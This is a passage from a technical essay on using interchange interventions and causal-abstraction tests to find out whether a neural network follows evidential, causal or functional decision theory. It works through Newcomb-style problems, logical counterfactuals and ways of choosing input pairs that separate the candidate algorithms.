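In the smoking case, K is whether the agent has the lesion. Smoking is worth 1 − 9 = −8 with the lesion and 1 − 1 = 0 without it, which averages to −4. Refraining is worth −9 with the lesion and −1 without it, which averages to −5. These are the same totals as before, but the calculation never produces an overall chance of cancer. An experimenter looking for a variable that holds 0.5, the chance of cancer if the agent smokes, would not find one and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't follow CDT.

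EDT can use the same order of steps with P(K | a) in place of P(K), which gives totals of −6.4 and −2.6. Neal quotes Lewis's warning that CDT has to use the unconditional probability of each hypothesis.

An algorithm can weight states by unconditional probabilities and still not compute CDT's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" instead of "the box is full" and "the box is empty". If the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever the agent chooses, an algorithm that weights these states by 0.99 and 0.01 gets EDT's values, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. "Right" and "wrong" aren't dependency hypotheses, because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction is right. An experimenter therefore has to find out what a network's states represent as well as whether their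 weights change with the act.

### Deliberation that repeats

The result of CDT's calculation sometimes changes one of its inputs. In a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must spend midnight in Damascus or Aleppo. Death, who is good at predicting where the man will go, will be waiting in the predicted city. Once the man leans towards Aleppo, he has evidence that Death will be there and that Damascus would be safer. If he then leans towards Damascus, he has evidence that Aleppo would be safer.

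Skyrms and Ellery Eells studied agents who keep revising the probabilities of their own acts until these settle. In a simple example, let *p* be the man's probability of going to Aleppo, and suppose he gives Death the same probability of being there. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Aleppo is worth 1 − *p* and Damascus is worth *p*. After each calculation, he changes *p* by a quarter of Aleppo's advantage. Starting from 0.7, *p* goes to 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525, and approaches 0.5.

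This is a loop, but in a single pass through a network, activations only affect those in later layers. The experimenter has to unroll the loop by giving each round its own copy of the variables: *p* in round one, the two values in round one, *p* in round two, and so on. They also have to guess the number of rounds, and each guess gives a different candidate algorithm. A language model that writes out its reasoning could spread the rounds over its text, since it reads what it has already written before producing each new word.

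Swaps in early rounds may have almost no effect on the result. If the experimenter sets *p* to 0.9 after the first round, it goes to 0.7, then 0.6, and still approaches 0.5. The experimenter has to make the swap late or look at the values in between.

It is also unclear what the algorithm should output. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce argue that in some problems rational deliberation ends in a set of probabilities for the acts. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood think that it should end in one act. A network could work either way, so the algorithm's final variable might be a set of probabilities or a single act.

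### Evidential decision theory with more evidence

Some versions of EDT keep its formula but change what the agent conditions on. The best known is Eells's tickle defence, which assumes that people can notice whatever inclines them to smoke. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, places this "tickle" on the causal path from the gene to smoking. Once the agent conditions on the tickle, smoking provides no further evidence about the gene.

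Suppose the lesion affects smoking only by causing an urge, and 90% of people with the urge have the lesion. An agent who feels the urge has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of cancer whichever act it chooses. EDT now values smoking at −7.2 and refraining at −8.2, so it smokes. CDT gets the same two values because it also takes the observed urge into account.

An experimenter can still tell EDT and CDT apart by removing the urge from the calculation. Under EDT, the probability of having the lesion goes back to 0.8 for smoking and 0.2 for refraining, so EDT refrains. Under CDT, it goes back to 0.5 for both acts, so CDT still smokes.

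Richard Jeffrey's ratification rule changes the calculation more. Before choosing, the agent supposes that it has decided on each act in turn and works out which act would then be best. If it had decided to smoke, the probability of the lesion would be 0.8, and smoking would be worth −6.4 and refraining −7.4. If it had decided to refrain, the probability would be 0.2, and smoking would still be better, at −1.6 compared with −2.6 for refraining. Smoking is therefore the only act the agent would still prefer after deciding on it. An algorithm for this rule compares four totals instead of two, so an experimenter could distinguish it from both ordinary EDT and CDT, even though it makes the same choice as CDT here.

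These versions make it harder to say what counts as EDT. Vassend argues that if defenders of both theories may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ. So "uses P(s | a)" is too loose a hypothesis to test on a network. The experimenter has to specify whether the network conditions on the act alone, on the act and an urge, or on the act and a decision, and then test that version.

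Critics doubt that the tickle defence always brings EDT into line with CDT. Lewis and John Pollock object that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich adds that even an agent who does know them may not know how they produce its choice. Simon Huttegger defends a version of the reconciliation for Newcomb's problem but accepts that it can fail if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

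Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which EDT and CDT disagree even if the agent knows her own mind perfectly. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Given the letter, paying means that the house has no termites and refusing means that it has them. EDT therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. CDT gives termites the same probability whether she pays or not, so it keeps the $1,000.

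## Writing logical-counterfactual expected utility as an algorithm

FDT requires an extra variable, the output of the agent's own decision procedure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's causal graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from this variable to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the arrows lead to the agent's act and the twin's act.

To evaluate an option, the agent sets a variable in its model to that option and recalculates everything downstream. In CDT, the variable represents a physical fact, what the agent's body does, while in FDT it represents a logical fact, what a certain function returns for a certain input.

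Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the relation behind these arrows subjunctive dependence. It holds when two systems compute the same function. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will any other, even if they share no history. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, and repainting one would not change the other.

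MacDermott and colleagues show that the twin prisoner's dilemma has two possible graphs, depending on what it means to change the agent's policy. It could mean changing the result of compiling the agent's source code on one machine, which leaves the twin's policy unchanged, or changing how that code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin's policy too. CDT uses the first graph and FDT uses the second.

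### Supposing something impossible

A procedure that returns "cooperate" for a given input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. If the agent is going to cooperate, "the procedure returns defect" is a contradiction. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. No possible world makes it true, so we can't evaluate it by looking at worlds where it holds, as we commonly do for an ordinary "what if". Classical logic doesn't help either, because a contradiction implies everything, so "if the procedure returned defect, I would get 2 points" and "if it returned defect, I would get nothing" are both true.

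Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this problem by having the agent imagine that it uses a different procedure. But Newcomb's predictor forecasts the output of the agent's real procedure. To make the forecast match the imagined act, the agent would also have to imagine every predictor of its real procedure forecasting as if that procedure behaved like the imagined one, which is the same impossible supposition.

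They regard the problem as technical and point out that people handle such suppositions fairly well. A mathematician can say how elliptic curves would differ if Fermat's last theorem were false. An agent that follows FDT also needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the procedure returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, are less confident. They ask which laws of logic would break if a deterministic program returned something other than what it returns, and what would happen to other programs, and they aren't sure that these questions have meaningful answers.

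MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody knows how an agent could learn the right answers. A CDT agent could in principle learn its causal graph from a randomised trial that assigns acts to similar agents, but no known experiment does this for a logical variable. Researchers also disagree about how strictly an agent's suppositions should respect logic. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* contrasts proposals that tie suppositions only loosely to logic with proposals on which an agent must give probability 0 to anything it has refuted.

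An experimenter therefore can't write down *the* algorithm for FDT. They have to choose a stand-in, and there are at least three.

### Surgery on a graph

The stand-in for logical counterfactuals that is closest to the original theory uses a graph supplied to the agent, showing what depends on its procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define a general operation for supposing a logical sentence true, so they supply this graph and apply Pearl's do operator to it. If F is the procedure's output, the dependence weight is P(s | do(F = a)).

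This is easy to write as a causal model, even for an imperfect twin. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The model needs one more variable, X, for whether the opponent copies or reverses. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent cooperates. If an experimenter lowers the network's probability that the opponent copies from 0.8 to 0.7, the values become 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent should defect.

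Drawing the graph is the hard part. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent that runs it in another programming language or in disguised form. Algorithms that only resemble the agent's are even harder to handle. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention the idea that an agent controls exact copies of itself completely and has less control over agents that are less similar to it, but they don't know how to make this precise.

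A language model may skip this work by taking the arrow from the prompt, which states that its opponent is an identical copy. Swaps could then show that the model uses the arrow, but not that it would draw the arrow correctly when the prompt doesn't specify the relation.

### Searching for proofs

Another stand-in uses proofs instead of a graph. The agent has descriptions of itself and its environment as programs, A() and E(), and looks for proofs connecting the two. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, it goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it looks for an act with a proof of "if A() returns this act, then E() returns this payoff", and it performs the first such act it finds.

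Against an exact twin, the agent tries to prove it can get each payoff, in the order 2, 1, 0, −1. It finds no proof for 2, because the twin runs the same program and can't cooperate while the agent defects. It then proves that cooperating yields 1, and cooperates. If an experimenter changed "found a proof that cooperating yields 1" from yes to no, the agent would keep searching, prove that defecting yields 0, and defect. This algorithm has no probabilities or expected utilities, so an experimenter looking only for those would miss it.

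A slightly different proof search fails badly in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof should exist.

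The reason is Löb's theorem. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, one can prove the statement. Let P be "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10, and a false condition implies anything.
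3. P would therefore be true if it had a proof, and the agent can prove this by going through steps 1 and 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that the $10 is worth nothing, and it can prove that only because it rejects the $10. Looking for the shortest proofs first helps in this simple case, but if the environment is harder to predict, the spurious proof can be shorter than the non-spurious one.

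Soares and Fallenstein's search avoids the trap when it evaluates its own acts. It performs the act named in the first proof it finds, which makes the "if" part true, so it gets the proven payoff. It can still fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program always picks Low, which yields 1, although Medium would yield 2 and High would yield 3. The search can prove that this program never picks Medium, so it can also prove that picking Medium would yield 3, and it may recommend Medium.

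Swaps could detect the same mistake in a network. Suppose a network takes the $5 and assigns the $10 a value of 0. An experimenter could change the network's prediction of its own choice from "$5" to "$10". If the value it assigns to the $10 then rose to 10, the original prediction was causing the low value.

A neural network is unlikely to run this proof search in full. Soares and Fallenstein's version requires determining whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do, and it can't handle payoffs that depend on chance. A network could more plausibly use a less strict method, such as inferring what a program does without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes learned agents that do this by reading an opponent's code.

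### Conditioning on logical uncertainty

The remaining stand-in treats the agent as still unsure of the procedure's output. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives probabilities to logical statements before it can prove or refute them. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and no efficiently computable trading strategy may be able to make unlimited profits at those prices without risking unlimited losses. For example, if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular digit is a 7. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests applying this method to the statement that an opponent's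 program cooperates.

An agent could use such probabilities to choose an action. Suppose that, partway through deliberating, it assigns probability 0.6 to "my procedure returns cooperate" and 0.57 to "my procedure returns cooperate and my twin cooperates". The probability that the twin cooperates, given that the procedure returns "cooperate", is then 0.57 / 0.6 = 0.95, so cooperating is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. If the agent is also 95% sure that its twin will do the same when the procedure returns "defect", defecting is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

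This is EDT's formula with the procedure's output in place of the act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention it as a possible evidential version of FDT, but no one has defined conditional probabilities that work for logical sentences known to be false. Once the agent is certain that its procedure returns "cooperate", the value of defecting becomes 0 divided by 0, so an experimenter would have to examine the network before it is certain of its output.

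Making the agent occasionally act at random would keep it uncertain about its own action, but it could learn the wrong lesson from the results. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would reject an applicant whose settled policy is to steal, but could not foresee a theft on a random impulse, so that theft might go unpunished. The result of an unpredictable act is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the procedure regularly returned that act.

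Logical induction also has limits as a model of a network. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as impractical, prove only that it works well in the long run, and note that it isn't an algorithm for making decisions. A network might have graded beliefs about its own output without meeting the standard for logical induction.

### What separates the rules in the twin prisoner's dilemma

EDT estimates the twin's act from the agent's own act, FDT estimates it from the procedure's output, and CDT uses a fixed probability *r* that the twin cooperates. Suppose a network is calculating the value of cooperating, and an experimenter changes one variable in that calculation from "cooperate" to "defect". The graphs imply the following results.

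| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change: chance that the twin cooperates** | 1 | *r* | 1 |
| **No change: value** | 1 | 2*r* − 1 | 1 |
| **Own act changed: chance that the twin cooperates** | 0 | *r* | 1 |
| **Own act changed: value** | 0 | 2*r* | 2 |
| **Procedure's output changed: chance that the twin cooperates** | No such variable | No such variable | 0 |
| **Procedure's output changed: value** | No such variable | No such variable | 0 |

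Changing the network's representation of its own act should change its estimate of the twin's act under EDT, but not under CDT or FDT. Changing its representation of the procedure's output should change both acts together under FDT. The most distinctive result is the value of 2, which the agent would get by defecting against a cooperating twin. FDT's calculation never includes that outcome unless someone intervenes.

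The final choice would reveal less. After the change to the agent's own act, the value stored under "cooperate" equals the value of defecting for EDT (both are 0) and for CDT (both are 2*r*), and an FDT agent still cooperates. The experimenter has to read the estimate or the value directly, or change the payoffs to break the ties.

This is a derivation from the graphs, not an experimental finding, and it depends on several assumptions:

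- **The network represents its act and its procedure's output separately.** With an exact twin the two always agree, so the experimenter needs other prompts to tell them apart, such as one in which the agent's hand may slip after it decides.
- **The network works out the twin's act from one of these variables during the calculation.** If it reads "identical copy" and retrieves the value of cooperating from memory, there is nothing to change.
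- **The agent doesn't think its act could cause the twin's.** In the case that Neal describes, where the agent might itself be the predictor's simulation, CDT's estimate of the forecast should move too.
- **EDT conditions on the act and does not represent the procedure.** A more elaborate version could infer the procedure's output from the act, and the twin's act from that output. Changing the output would then move the twin's act but leave the agent's own act where it was, whereas FDT would move both.

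The last assumption matters most. MacDermott and colleagues also define an "updateless" EDT that conditions on the agent's whole decision rule. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it estimates both acts from that rule, so it would give the same results as FDT in every row of the table.

### Choosing a policy before observing

In the cases so far, the agent observes nothing before choosing. FDT also differs from the other theories when the agent does observe something, as in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. If the agent sees the million dollars, it can be certain the money is there, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000.

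An agent that selects policies instead compares complete plans, each of which gives an act for every possible observation. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, there are four plans:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

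The agent picks the second plan and looks at the box. When it sees the million, it follows the plan and leaves the $1,000 behind.

The algorithm also has to loop over observations the agent did not make. Even when the agent sees a full box, the algorithm must calculate what the agent would do and receive if the box were empty. An experimenter could test for this calculation by lowering the network's estimate of the predictor's accuracy from 99% to 50%. The best plan would then be to take both boxes whatever the agent sees, so the network should switch from one box to both. EDT and CDT would take both boxes before and after the change, because they don't use the predictor's accuracy once they know the box is full.

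MacDermott and colleagues point out that this takes two changes to the calculation. The agent must choose a policy instead of an act, and it must stop conditioning on what it has seen. Neither change requires a logical variable. A version of CDT with both changes takes one box here but still defects against its twin. So evidence that a network selects policies is not evidence that it treats its twin as downstream of its own procedure.

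The original FDT calculation differs slightly in that the agent intervenes on its procedure's output for the observation it actually made, though Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version with whole policies. Both versions let the agent imagine that a different choice would have led to a different observation. Suppose the chance of termites in the termite case is 10%. The letter then arrives 90% of the time if the agent's procedure pays on receiving it, and 10% of the time if the procedure refuses. The chance of termites is the same either way, so FDT refuses, as CDT does. But under FDT, unlike CDT, the estimated chance of receiving the letter should change with the option under consideration.

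Policy selection is simple enough to run on a computer. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of candidate policies, calculates each one's value in a world model that may depend on the policy, and acts on the best one. It judges each policy by its worst case among the environments it considers possible, so it computes an ordinary expected utility only when it considers just one environment possible. Demski and Garrabrant worry about whether policy selection scales, because an agent can plan for every observation only if it can foresee them all, and a realistic agent keeps meeting possibilities it hadn't thought of.

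### What a match could support

A successful test would support the stand-in the experimenter wrote down. If swaps show that a network represents its procedure's output, and that changing this representation changes both twins' acts, that would be evidence for surgery on a graph with a logical variable. It would not show that the network can handle logically impossible suppositions in general, or what it does when nobody has supplied the graph. The stand-ins agree about an exact twin, but an agent that conditions on its procedure's output can no longer evaluate the alternatives once it knows its own choice, whereas graph surgery still lets it do so.

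One reply is that a useful substitute may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares care mainly that the agent's imagined scenarios change in the right places, and leave open how it does this. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems. Updateless EDT needs only correlations, so it avoids the question of how to learn logical dependencies. It seems to disagree with FDT only in contested cases such as the smoking lesion.

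This reply is convincing if the aim is to predict whether a network will cooperate with copies of itself. It is weaker when the opponent only partly resembles the network, because nobody can yet say which graph FDT should use in that case. There is therefore no agreed answer to compare the stand-in with.

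## Choosing inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree

An interchange intervention can distinguish between two candidate algorithms only if they predict different outputs after it. A discriminating pair is a base input and a source input for which the predictions differ. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside language models, describes the choice of source input as largely defining the task, and fixes in advance which source goes with which base.

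### A swap that reverses the choice

A scaled-down Newcomb's problem provides an example. A good state (the opaque box is full) pays 10, and the bad state pays nothing. Act A takes only the opaque box. Act B takes both boxes, which adds *k*. The good state has probability *p* if the agent does A and 1 − *p* if it does B. Conditional expected utility is then

EU(A) = 10p

EU(B) = 10(1 − p) + k

| | p | k | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
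|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | 0.95 | 8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | A |
| **Source** | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | A |
| **Base with the source's dependence weights** | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | B |

In the last row, the experimenter runs the base prompt but inserts the source's weights, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The payoffs still come from the base, so the algorithm switches to B.

Neither prompt by itself makes the network answer B. If the neurons hold only the network's answer, the swap replaces one "A" with another and the network still answers A. It also answers A if the neurons don't affect the choice, or if they hold *k* (9.5 against 2.5).

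*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) gives a pair with the same structure for the language model Alpaca, which had to say whether an amount of money fell within a price bracket. In the base, the amount is $1.50 and the bracket runs from $2.50 to $7.50. In the source, the amount is $9.50 and the bracket runs from $3.50 to $8.50. The right answer to both is "no", because the first amount is too low and the second too high. But if the model stores whether the amount is above the lower bound, inserting that stored value from the source into the base should make it answer "yes".

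When a task has many possible answers, one pair of inputs can separate several algorithms at once. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models look things up in a list. In their base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. If the activations swapped in from the source prompt hold a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the base. If they hold the name "Ann", it should answer "ale". If they point directly to the word "pie", it should answer "pie". All three differ from the original answer, "tea".

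The result was still ambiguous because "pie" was also the source's answer, so the swap might have carried that answer over. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built new pairs in which the source's answer was a food missing from the base, such as cod. A pointer to "cod" would have no target in the base prompt, while a carried-over answer would still make the model say "cod". The model did not answer "cod" after this swap. It did when they made the same swap one layer later, which ruled out the possibility that the model avoids naming foods that are absent from its prompt.

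With only two acts, a single pair can separate the algorithms into at most two groups. In the example above, an answer of B fits neurons that hold both dependence weights, but it also fits neurons that hold only the value of A, since 8 is less than the base's 8.5. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that when the output is yes or no, telling apart C groups of candidates takes at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case, so eight groups need at least three.

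### A shortcut that makes the same choices

A harder rival comes from rearranging the comparison. A is better than B when 10*p* > 10(1 − *p*) + *k*, which is the same as

p > 0.5 + k/20

A network could learn this threshold rule without computing the value of either act. In the base input, the threshold is 0.9 and *p* is 0.95, so the rule chooses A. In the source input, the threshold is 0.6 and *p* is 0.8, so the rule chooses A again. When the source's *p* replaces the base's, 0.8 is below the threshold of 0.9, so the rule chooses B. The rule agrees with conditional expected utility for every *p* and *k*, and after every swap of *p*, so more swaps of *p* can't show which of the two the network implements.

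Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so it does not measure how a candidate algorithm reaches them, as Muratore and Mathis point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026).

The Alignment Forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* shows that causal scrubbing has the same limit. In its example, a circuit takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis that the circuit checks whether x₀ > x₁ got a perfect score, although the circuit compares reciprocals. A more detailed hypothesis can fail even when a vague one passes. The post also reports results for 24 hypotheses about the order in which a circuit adds four digits. All of them give the right total, but those with the wrong intermediate sums scored worse.

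The expected utility algorithm stores the value of each act separately, so an experimenter can change the value of A and leave the value of B alone. The threshold rule has no counterpart to this change. Inserting the source's value of A into the base makes A worth 8 and B worth 8.5, so the algorithm chooses B. But a network that uses the threshold rule would also choose B if the experimenter had mistaken *p* for the value of A. A second source, with *p* = 0.88 and *k* = 2, distinguishes the two cases.

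| Variable swapped into the base | Source with p = 0.8 | Source with p = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected utility: both weights** | B (8 against 10) | B (8.8 against 9.2) |
| **Expected utility: value of A alone** | B (8 against 8.5) | A (8.8 against 8.5) |
| **Expected utility: value of B alone** | A (9.5 against 4) | A (9.5 against 3.2) |
| **Threshold rule: p** | B (0.8 against 0.9) | B (0.88 against 0.9) |
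| **Threshold rule: the threshold** | A (0.95 against 0.6) | A (0.95 against 0.6) |
| **Either rule: the verdict** | A | A |

Only neurons that hold the value of A should produce B with the first source and A with the second. No variable in the threshold rule produces both results.

There is a reasonable case for counting a network that uses the shortcut as computing expected utility. The shortcut weighs the same probability against the same payoffs, and a programmer asked to speed up an expected-utility calculation for this one problem might write this rule.

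But the shortcut depends on there being two acts, a prize of 10, and two probabilities of the good state that add up to 1. If the prize rises to 20, with *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 8, A is worth 16 and B is worth 12. The shortcut still picks A only if *p* exceeds 0.9, so it picks B. It also can't evaluate a third option. It seems more accurate to say that a network using the shortcut makes the choices that expected utility recommends in one family of problems.

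The shortcut may still show which decision theory a network is closer to. If the prompt says that the act and the state have a common cause and the network still compares *p* with the threshold, it is using the probability of the state given the act, as EDT does and CDT does not. An experimenter who only wants to know which dependence weights the network uses can accept the shortcut as a match, but claiming that the network computes expected utility also requires the swaps of single values.

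### How easy pairs inflate the score

EDT and CDT often agree. If the act causes the state, they use the same weights, so they predict the same output after any swap of *p* or *k*. If a common cause explains the correlation, CDT gives the good state the same probability for both acts, so it always chooses B when *k* is positive.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 pairs, and the EDT and CDT algorithms predict the same output on 800 of them. A network that follows CDT perfectly also matches EDT on those 800, so it scores 80% against the EDT algorithm overall but 0% on the 200 discriminating pairs, where the two predictions differ. Another network might match EDT on all 200 discriminating pairs but fail on 200 of the others. It would also score 80% overall, but its results would be much better evidence for EDT over CDT. Experimenters should therefore report the score on the discriminating pairs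 alone.

Even this score can mislead if one theory always predicts the same answer. In the problem above, CDT chooses B whenever a common cause explains the correlation, so a pair distinguishes the theories only if EDT chooses A. A network that always answers A would match EDT's predictions on 100% of these pairs.

A mirror-image problem corrects this. Suppose B subtracts 8 instead of adding 8, and *p* is 0.05. EDT values A at 0.5 and B at 9.5 − 8 = 1.5, so it chooses B, while CDT chooses A. If the discriminating pairs are split evenly between the two kinds, a network that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

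A candidate algorithm can also get a perfect score without explaining how the network computes its output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They compared algorithms that store one number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. The algorithm that stores the complete sum and then outputs it was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it doesn't show how the network adds. Similarly, an algorithm that stores the choice and then outputs it would fit a network that uses EDT, CDT or any other decision rule.

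Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an accuracy of 70% means that an explanation is mostly right or that it could be completely misleading. We can't tell from the percentage alone, so it helps to know which pairs the network failed on and what a rival algorithm predicted for them.

Some researchers select pairs by whether the swap should change the output. In a study of networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues called a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the candidate algorithm's output. They tested a million pairs drawn from 1,000 examples and used the impactful ones to isolate the effect of the swap. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) constructs every pair so that the predicted output differs from the original.

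This filter catches neurons that do nothing, since swapping them leaves the output unchanged, but it does not separate the decision theories. When the act causes the state, lowering *p* from 0.95 to 0.8 in the base changes the choice from A to B under both EDT and CDT, so the pair is impactful under both theories but cannot distinguish them. The filter would also discard some of the best tests of EDT, in which EDT predicts that a swap will change nothing.

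### Predictions that nothing will change

EDT ignores why the act and the state are correlated. Suppose the act causes the state in the base prompt, but the two have a common cause in the source prompt. Both prompts have *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 8. If the experimenter inserts the source's representation of the causal relation into the base, EDT still compares 9.5 with 8.5 and chooses A, while CDT switches to B.

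If the network keeps answering A, the result fits EDT, but overwriting the wrong neurons would produce the same result. For example, overwriting neurons that track the prompt's punctuation would leave the answer at A, as EDT predicts. An experimenter who chose neurons by how well the results matched EDT would therefore have no reason to prefer the neurons that represent the relation over the ones that track punctuation.

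The remedy is a positive control, a case in which the same swap should have a visible effect. Muratore and Mathis use such interventions in a task about the attributes of named entities. Swapping an entity's continent should change the model's answer to a question about its continent, but not to a question about its language.

For the decision problem, the experimenter could use the same description and ask either which act to choose or whether forcing the agent to do A would make the good state more likely. After the swap, the answer to the second question should change from yes to no, but if the network follows EDT, its choice should stay at A.

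Putting the question after the description makes this control fairly clean. In the language models that *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* studies, the activations for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. The activations for the description are therefore the same whichever question follows, so the experimenter can make exactly the same swap in both cases.

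If the control fails, the unchanged choice is not evidence for anything. If it succeeds, the unchanged choice is evidence for EDT, but it has two other possible explanations. The network might store the relation in two places and use one to answer questions and the other to choose. Or it might store several copies, any one of which is enough to keep its choice at A. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that changing one copy at a time systematically misses such causes, so the experimenter has to change all the copies together, as with the majority vote described earlier.

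Mueller also uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to explain why a swap can matter inside a network without changing its output. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and the hiker survived because of ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

Choosing the wrong base can mislead the experimenter in a similar way. With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 8, CDT compares 8 with 10 when the act causes the state, and chooses B. Changing the relation to a common cause changes CDT's weights and values, but it still chooses B. The unchanged choice would wrongly suggest that the relation doesn't affect CDT's calculation.

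Each theory predicts that some swaps will change the choice and others won't. The table shows the choice before and after each swap, with *k* = 8 throughout and *p* = 0.95 in the first two rows.

| Swap | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From "the act causes the state" to "common cause"** | A, then A | A, then B | A, then B |
| **From "common cause" to "a predictor runs the same computation"** | A, then A | B, then B | B, then A |
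| **From p = 0.8 to p = 0.95, with a common cause** | B, then A | B, then B | B, then B |

Intervening only on irrelevant neurons would change nothing in any row, and none of the theories predicts that. But the first two swaps act on the network's representation of the relation, and the last acts on its representation of *p*. An experimenter who found *p* but not the relation would see a change only in the last row, as EDT predicts. A result that matches EDT therefore needs the positive control more than one that matches FDT, because FDT predicts a change for both swaps of the relation.

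### Inputs that always go together

The choice of inputs also matters when two of their features are perfectly correlated. Consider a circuit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It copies x₁ to an intermediate step and then to the output, and x₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The candidate algorithm has one input, one intermediate step and one output, and the alignment map matches the algorithm's input to x₂. On (0, 0), both the circuit and the algorithm return 0. If the experimenter inserts the intermediate value from (1, 1), both return 1. Every such swap has the same effect on both, so the algorithm passes, even though it wrongly makes x₂ the cause of the output. The input (1, 0) reveals the mistake, because the circuit returns 1 and the algorithm returns 0.

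The point of looking inside a network is to learn how it produces its output, and the algorithm gets this wrong even for (0, 0) and (1, 1). So it isn't a fair description even if x₁ and x₂ are always equal. It is more useful to claim a match only for inputs where x₁ = x₂ and state that condition openly. Testing more inputs helps but can't rule out every such case, because for any finite list of inputs, someone could build a network that fits the algorithm on the whole list and departs from it elsewhere.

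A predictor who is never wrong creates the same problem, because its forecast always equals the agent's act. With *k* = 8, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent does B** | 18 | 8 |

If the predictor is never wrong, the only payoffs that occur are 10 and 8. A network could store the forecast and compute the payoff from that alone, and an algorithm that computes the payoff from the act would still fit the network. The network might not use probabilities at all. If it has learned that A yields 10 and B yields *k*, it makes the same choices as EDT when *p* = 1.

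To test whether the network represents the act and the forecast separately, an experimenter needs predictors who are sometimes wrong, and prompts that describe particular mistakes. If it does, a swap that changes only the forecast from A to B should lower the payoff the network assigns to A from 10 to 0. Exact twins raise the same difficulty as perfect predictors, because their choices always match.

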